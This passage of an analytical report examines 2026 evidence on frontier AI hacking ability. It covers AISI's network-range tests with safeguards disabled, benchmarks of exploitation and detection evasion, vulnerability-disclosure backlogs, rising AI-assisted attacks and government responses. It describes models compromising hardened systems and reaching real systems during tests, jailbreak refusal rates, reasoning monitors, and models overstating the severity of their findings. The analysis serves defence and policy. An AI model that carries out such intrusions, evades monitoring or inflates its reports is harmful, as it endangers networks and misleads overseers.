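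*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) explains that the test conditions were easier than those on a real company's network. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. The network had automatic protections, but no security team was watching it, so the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access once defenders responded. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

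AISI also mistakenly gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold. This made Zero Energy a weaker test of breaking in from outside than it was supposed to be. The error matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, where the attacker also starts with access. It also doesn't explain why Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded, assuming all three had the same extra access. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

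AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because once a model has solved a range, the range can't measure what else the model could have done. That is fair for ability in the laboratory, but the results don't establish a minimum for attacks on a company with a good security team, because the test didn't include one.

### A test with no history

Nobody can calculate how far ahead of trend the Astra models were on Zero Energy, because there are no earlier results to form a trend. Scores rose from zero to 100% between two successive models, but that happens on almost any pass-or-fail test whose difficulty falls between the two models' abilities. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but says it can't quantify the difference, so results from the two ranges can't be combined into one trend line.

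Knowing how far Sol got would help in judging the size of the step up to GPT-6 Astra. The step could have been small if Sol's runs usually ended just short of the goal, but it was probably large if Sol never found a first weakness. AISI's headline results show only that Sol never solved the range. Partial progress is also harder to score than it was on The Last Ones, because a network without a planted route has no fixed list of 32 steps to count.

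AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. In the table, GPT-6 Astra took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra. If Sol were slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same factor, its typical solution would have taken about 118 hours, or nearly five days. Most of its runs would then have failed under the four-day limit, even though the improvement from Sol to GPT-6 Astra was no larger than the one from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a guess, but the published scores don't rule it out.

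The median time and cost are more useful for forecasting than the success rate, which is already at its maximum of 12 out of 12. Future models could still solve the range faster or for less money, for example in five hours or for $20. If AISI keeps the conditions fixed, Zero Energy could eventually have a trend line.

The designers' surprise is also evidence, of the same kind as the forecasting contests in which people underestimated AI progress. The designers knew the earlier results well but wrongly expected the range to last. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. But the range took five months to build, so the work began around June, when the best models were much weaker. An expectation formed then would have been out of date by 1 September, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

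### Tests that older models had taken

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, has results that go back further. Its CyScenarioBench measures whether a model can plan and complete a long attack. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular in June that scores reported by different developers were comparable.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 29% |
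| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 27–28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn | 59% |

The two figures for Sol come from separate reports, the first using 11 scenarios and the second ten. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* judged the model only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had also found the most serious vulnerabilities that Sol found, and each success cost about the same or slightly more with Sol. In July, OpenAI's newest model was doing no better than Mythos Preview had in April, so an observer could reasonably have concluded that the spring jump was over and the old trend was catching up.

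Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* then reported more than twice Sol's success rate. Part of that rise was OpenAI catching up. Astra scored 32 percentage points higher than Sol, but 22 points higher than Mythos 5, the best earlier model in the table. A 22-point gain is still large, and nobody designed the test around Astra.

Many challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's newest suite, require a model to discover a vulnerability as well as exploit it, which fills the gap Epoch AI complained of in June. The targets are current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

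| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. A bigger budget can't explain these extra discoveries, because Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's at the same assumed price per token. The case for a jump in discovery is therefore much stronger for Astra than it was for Mythos Preview.

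The difficulty labels are poor guides to what is difficult for models. Sol did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "easy" ones, and Astra did better on "hard" than on "medium". Sol's overall score also changed between the reports, from 19 of 197 challenges (10%) to 34 of 226 (15%), although the model was nominally the same. Irregular compared both models on the same version of the test. Comparing Astra's new score with Sol's old one would have made the jump look much bigger.

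The models' ability to avoid detection by security tools hardly changed. On Irregular's evasion tests, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, compared with 54% for GPT-5.5 in the earlier report. Zero Energy had no human defenders watching for attacks, so a model could succeed there without going unnoticed. It would need to go unnoticed on a defended network, so the Astra models may have improved much less at attacking defended networks than their perfect record suggests.

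Sources also differ about well-protected targets. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI reported that, in assessments led by its experts, Astra compromised a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system using previously unknown vulnerabilities. Both reports can be true, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and the targets and the experts' role may have differed. But OpenAI's results are more impressive and come from the model's developer, so independent testers should try to repeat them.

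### Old vulnerabilities and new ones

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Sol had scored 78.5%. The vulnerabilities in that benchmark are public, so a model may have seen discussions of them or working exploits during training. This worried OpenAI, so it built a second version from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. On the newer set, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

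Memorisation may have helped Astra on the older set, but the fall from 100% to 39% doesn't show by how much, because other differences between the sets could also have lowered the score. The newer set counts only exploits that run an attacker's code, while the public benchmark, as Epoch AI describes it, gives credit for partial progress. Some of the newer set's 20 vulnerabilities may not allow full success, so the highest possible score could be well below 100%.

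Sol's 5.5% is misleading too. OpenAI explains in a footnote that the benchmark stops a model after 300 turns, and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's lead on recent vulnerabilities is therefore better described as a little over threefold, not sevenfold, and even that ratio is rough because it is based on only 20 vulnerabilities.

Astra also beat Sol on ExploitGym, by 42.4% to 30.3%. Neither model is likely to have memorised the vulnerabilities in this benchmark, so Astra's advantage probably does not come entirely from remembering old exploits. Sol, in July, was barely ahead of Mythos 5, a rival from June that scored 28.4%, so the large step again came with Astra. If Epoch AI is right that only about 65% of ExploitGym's tasks are solvable, Astra has already solved roughly two-thirds of the solvable ones, and this benchmark too will soon be of little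 use for measuring the next jump.

Testers could get round this problem by building a set like OpenAI's newer one every three months from the latest vulnerabilities, which models would have had little chance to memorise. They could then run several old models on each set along with the latest model. The old models' scores would show whether that quarter's vulnerabilities were easier or harder than usual, so it would be much harder to attribute a jump by the new model to memorisation or an easier test.

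## What followed in attacks, repairs and government action

AISI's ranges measure what a model can do. That capability causes harm only when someone uses it successfully against a real target. In 2026 the capability came first, and defenders soon used it to find enormous numbers of software flaws. British officials did not report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks until November. Harm is measured far less well than capability or defensive use.

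### A record year for finding flaws

A disclosed vulnerability normally gets an entry in an international catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The catalogue gained about 35,000 entries in the first half of 2026, judging by the figures in Garrity (2026), *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. By 9 November the year's total was 93,450, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), so the monthly average rose from about 6,000 in the first half of the year to more than 13,000 since then. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), from the technology site Clubic, put the total above 100,000 by mid-November.

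Forecasters who had already noticed the surge still underestimated it. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a mid-year update from FIRST, an association of security response teams. CVE entries were running more than 46% above FIRST's original forecast, a pace that would bring the year's total to roughly 66,000. With six weeks left in the year, the actual total was already about 50% higher than that.

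A new entry shows that somebody found and reported a flaw, which may have existed for years. FIRST's team attributes the rise to changes in reporting as well as to AI, so part of it may be a measurement effect. AI's share of the rise is hard to measure because finders often don't mention their tools. Garrity found 1,061 vulnerabilities that public sources attributed to AI-assisted discovery, about 3% of the entries for the first half of the year, but AI's true share could be far larger.

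Software makers also fixed far more flaws. Microsoft repaired over 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the number to language models (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in the same month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

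A fix protects users only after they install it. Tenable (2026), citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that the median time to patch had risen from 32 days to 43 even before the surge. Garrity found that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The two medians cover different sets of vulnerabilities, so the difference between them isn't a safety margin, but both changes favor attackers.

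Attackers exploit only a small share of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue, and that share has stayed near 1.4% this year. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.9% for the first half of 2025. Even at the lower share, a doubled total would mean more exploited vulnerabilities. If 1.9% held for all of 2025, attackers newly exploited at most about 950 vulnerabilities that year. At 1.4%, the first 100,000 entries of 2026 would correspond to 1,400, an increase of at least 47%.

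That increase had not appeared by June. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months, although new entries had risen by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers can begin exploiting a flaw months or years after it becomes public, so it is too early to say whether exploitation will rise as much as new entries have.

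### The backlog in Anthropic's ledger

Project Glasswing shows why flaws can be found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic gives partners access to Mythos Preview, and it also searches open-source software itself and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after each program. The table compares Anthropic's figures for May, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), with those it gave in November (Anthropic, 2026).

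| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched reports doubled while the backlog tripled. Over those months maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent nothing more. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some must be false alarms.

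Anthropic's models had flagged many more candidate vulnerabilities than these reports cover. By November the total was 37,966, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check its findings. The new service lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, which shifts some of the checking to them.

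The maintainer of curl, the data-transfer tool in which Mythos Preview had found so little in the spring, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The maintainer had therefore rejected about three-quarters of those he had judged. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are real, but this figure covers only those that outside firms had reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The models also overstate severity. In September, Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

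VulnCheck's November review gives a worse picture of repairs than the table does. It counts only 217 fixes, including 15 added since September, and 4,866 vulnerabilities that maintainers have been told about but have not fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to two separate counts by Anthropic. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in the public ledger, while the 629 are all reported flaws for which maintainers have released a repair. The broader count was 421 in September, so by that measure maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in the two months for which VulnCheck found 15.

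Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. The ledger is therefore good evidence that the repair system for open-source software is overloaded, but a poor measure of what Glasswing achieved overall.

### When attacks began to rise

For most of the year, attacks did not follow the same pattern as discoveries. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that Garrity could attribute to AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. However, Google disrupted the first known campaign built on a zero-day exploit that AI had developed, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*.

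On 22 September the security news site The Record reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The article also notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests over the summer, most of them by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These were tests that went wrong, not criminal attacks, but they showed that the models' skills work outside a simulated network, at least against weak defences.

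On 3 November Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts had still not seen exploitation increase in step with discoveries. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

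All three reports can be true. The first appeared when the rise was only beginning, and the NCSC's later statement was about AI-assisted attacks rather than exploitation in general. If a country suffers 1,000 attacks a month and the number assisted by AI goes from 20 to 100, AI-assisted attacks rise fivefold. But the total grows by at most 8%, and not at all if AI only replaces human effort in attacks that would have happened anyway. The NCSC didn't give these counts, so outsiders can't tell how large the marked rise it reported was or how much damage it did.

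According to the NCSC, attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model plan and carry out an attack step by step. Security teams had originally built such tools to test their own networks. Attackers combined them with cheap open models, or with closed models they accessed through illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one framework, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

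This is weak evidence that the spring jump in hacking ability had reached criminals. Mythos Preview stood out for writing difficult exploits, which an attacker with a stolen password doesn't need. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that roughly matched Mythos 5, became available for download on 4 November, about two months after attacks began to rise. Illegal resellers could have supplied a stronger model, so the newest closed models could still have contributed.

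The spread of ordinary progress into cheap models better explains the timing of the attacks. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that AISI tested in July, performed about as well as closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump. AI-assisted attacks started rising seven to ten months after those closed models appeared. Use lagged behind capability, as Kapoor and colleagues expected, but by months rather than decades.

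A quiet summer is therefore poor evidence that the jump was unreal or harmless. GLM-5.2 came out about three months before attacks started to rise. If attackers take as long to adopt Kimi K3.1 Pro, the effects of Mythos-level hacking would start to show around February 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a single case, but it can be checked this coming winter.

### What each decision rested on

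When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April, it had its own test results and said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Nobody had reported a general rise in AI-assisted attacks, and the first outside estimate of the model's lead came a month later. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that in May the company explained the restriction by saying that safeguards had not kept pace with capabilities and that many companies would soon have equally capable models. Anthropic therefore based the restriction on one model's results and a forecast that any head start would be short.

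On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers got them back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the order as part of what is now, in practice, a licensing system. The order is the hardest decision of the year to classify. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials are applying a threshold, reacting to one result or making a national security judgement.

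Later in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence, saying, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The warning rested on a trend, and it would have made sense whether Mythos Preview was three weeks ahead or seven months. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* infers that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users. The US joined the warning within two weeks of using export controls to keep two models off the market. If the inference is right, that order is consistent with the warning only if it was meant to gain a little time.

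Earlier in the year, the NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) had made a similar forecast, telling organisations to prepare for a wave of patches covering decades of neglected repairs. Microsoft's and Linux's October totals suggest that the wave arrived.

OpenAI's decision about Astra is the clearest case of a threshold prompting action. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before, after tests over the past few days, that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It announced isolated test environments, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt risky activity. OpenAI did not need to estimate how far Astra was ahead of trend or find evidence of attacks, because neither is part of the Critical threshold.

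OpenAI rated Astra Critical 25 days later, on 1 September, and released it that month with its hacking abilities restricted. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reports that a group of testers would get the full abilities first, and a separate programme would then provide wider access.

The NCSC's advice of 1 December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), relied most heavily on AISI's finding, reported the same day, that two Astra models had solved Zero Energy. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those without basic protections. It cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation.

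The advice also used the trend in open-weight models, which have been trailing the frontier by four to six months. The NCSC therefore expects comparable abilities to reach them during 2027. It told organisations to take systems off the internet where possible, retire equipment they can't patch, and install fixes "within hours (rather than days)", compared with the median of 43 days that Verizon reported.

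### Time gained and access lost

Anthropic's restriction gave its partners a head start of about seven months when measured against open-weight models, but only 16 days when measured against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking as the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The industry's convention, which Anthropic follows, allows 90 days between discovering a vulnerability and publishing it, so a flaw reported on 7 April would have become public on 6 July. Seven months is long enough for two full disclosure periods and some time to install the patches.

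Critics doubt that the model was special enough to need restricting. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check. The ledger offers some support for his view, since findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. VulnCheck had warned that the longer findings waited, the more likely somebody else was to discover them. Garrity had already counted 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them.

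If other people can find the same flaws without Mythos Preview, so can attackers. This weakens the case for restricting the model but strengthens the case for using it quickly on as much software as possible. Some of the duplicates may be repeated findings from Anthropic's own scans, though, and those would not show what others can find without the model.

Limited access disadvantaged defenders outside the programme. Anthropic's scanning service, available to any open-source project, opened in October, six months after the announcement. Wider access in April might not have produced many more repairs, because too few people were available to check findings and write fixes. But maintainers with access to the model could have used it for some of that work instead of waiting for reports.

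During the year, governments tried the technology on their own systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, calls the hacking abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5 a "step-change" and describes work to apply frontier models to public-sector defence. One British project, planned as a four-week pilot, expanded into live government networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

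Extra time is worth less if attackers make better use of it than defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers will make better use of it for now. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI works on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off staff or shut down the business, so a person has to approve each action. In its annual report, however, the NCSC expects the structural advantage to stay with defenders, because they own their networks and can change them. Both may be right if attackers benefit first and defenders later. In that case, a few months' delay is most valuable now.

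The rule for acting under doubt also makes some of the NCSC's advice easier to justify than the rest. Removing an unused system from the internet has little downside, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Patching within hours leaves less time for testing, so a hospital needs stronger evidence to justify it.

OpenAI's decision looks good given what it knew at the time. The August pause was partial and reversible, and the company completed its assessment less than a month later. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban an account after the first few, so monitoring matters as much as the refusal rate.

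The NCSC's reliance on a published test also shortened the time that organisations following its advice had to prepare. If open-weight models reach Astra's level four to seven months after 1 September, they will do so between January and April 2027. An organisation that began preparing on the day of OpenAI's rating had that whole period, while one that waited for the NCSC's advice had one to four months left. The three-month wait provided independent confirmation from a government body, whereas the September rating came from a company assessing its own product. That confirmation justified more confidence in the rating, but organisations could have taken the cheapest precautions without it.

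### Evidence that could settle the argument

No disaster on the scale that people feared in April had followed by early December. The restrictions may have prevented one, or none might have happened even without them. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, and attackers have exploited two of them. At the overall exploitation rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about six. Maintainers may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, the flaws may have been less useful to attackers than average, or attackers may not have got to them yet. The difference is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

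Better data could separate these explanations.

| Comparison | Restrictions probably helped if | Restrictions were probably unnecessary if |
|---|---|---|
| Older and open-weight models search the same unpatched code as Mythos Preview, with equal budgets | They miss most of the serious flaws | They find most of them |
| Software that partners scanned in April against similar software that they scanned months later | Attackers exploited the early group less | Attackers exploited both equally |
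| Date when users installed each fix against the date when a public model could exploit the flaw | Early access moved many fixes ahead of that date | The fixes would have come first anyway |
| Requests that Anthropic and OpenAI blocked | Many came from capable attackers with no equally good alternative | Few did, or the attackers simply switched to another model |

The first comparison is the easiest, since old versions of open-source programs remain available. Testers would have to use models trained before the flaws became public, so that the flaws were not in the training data. The second would need care, because Anthropic chose large and important organisations as partners, and these probably already had better security teams. If early scanning cut the exploitation rate from 1.4% to 0.7%, researchers would also need more than 3,000 vulnerabilities in each group to have a good chance of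 detecting the difference.

Incident reports could help sooner. The NCSC, the FBI and private security firms investigate many attacks and could publish which model the attacker used, whether the vulnerability was already public, and how long a patch had been available. If Mythos-level models start to affect attacks in 2027, those reports should show attackers moving from known vulnerabilities to new ones.
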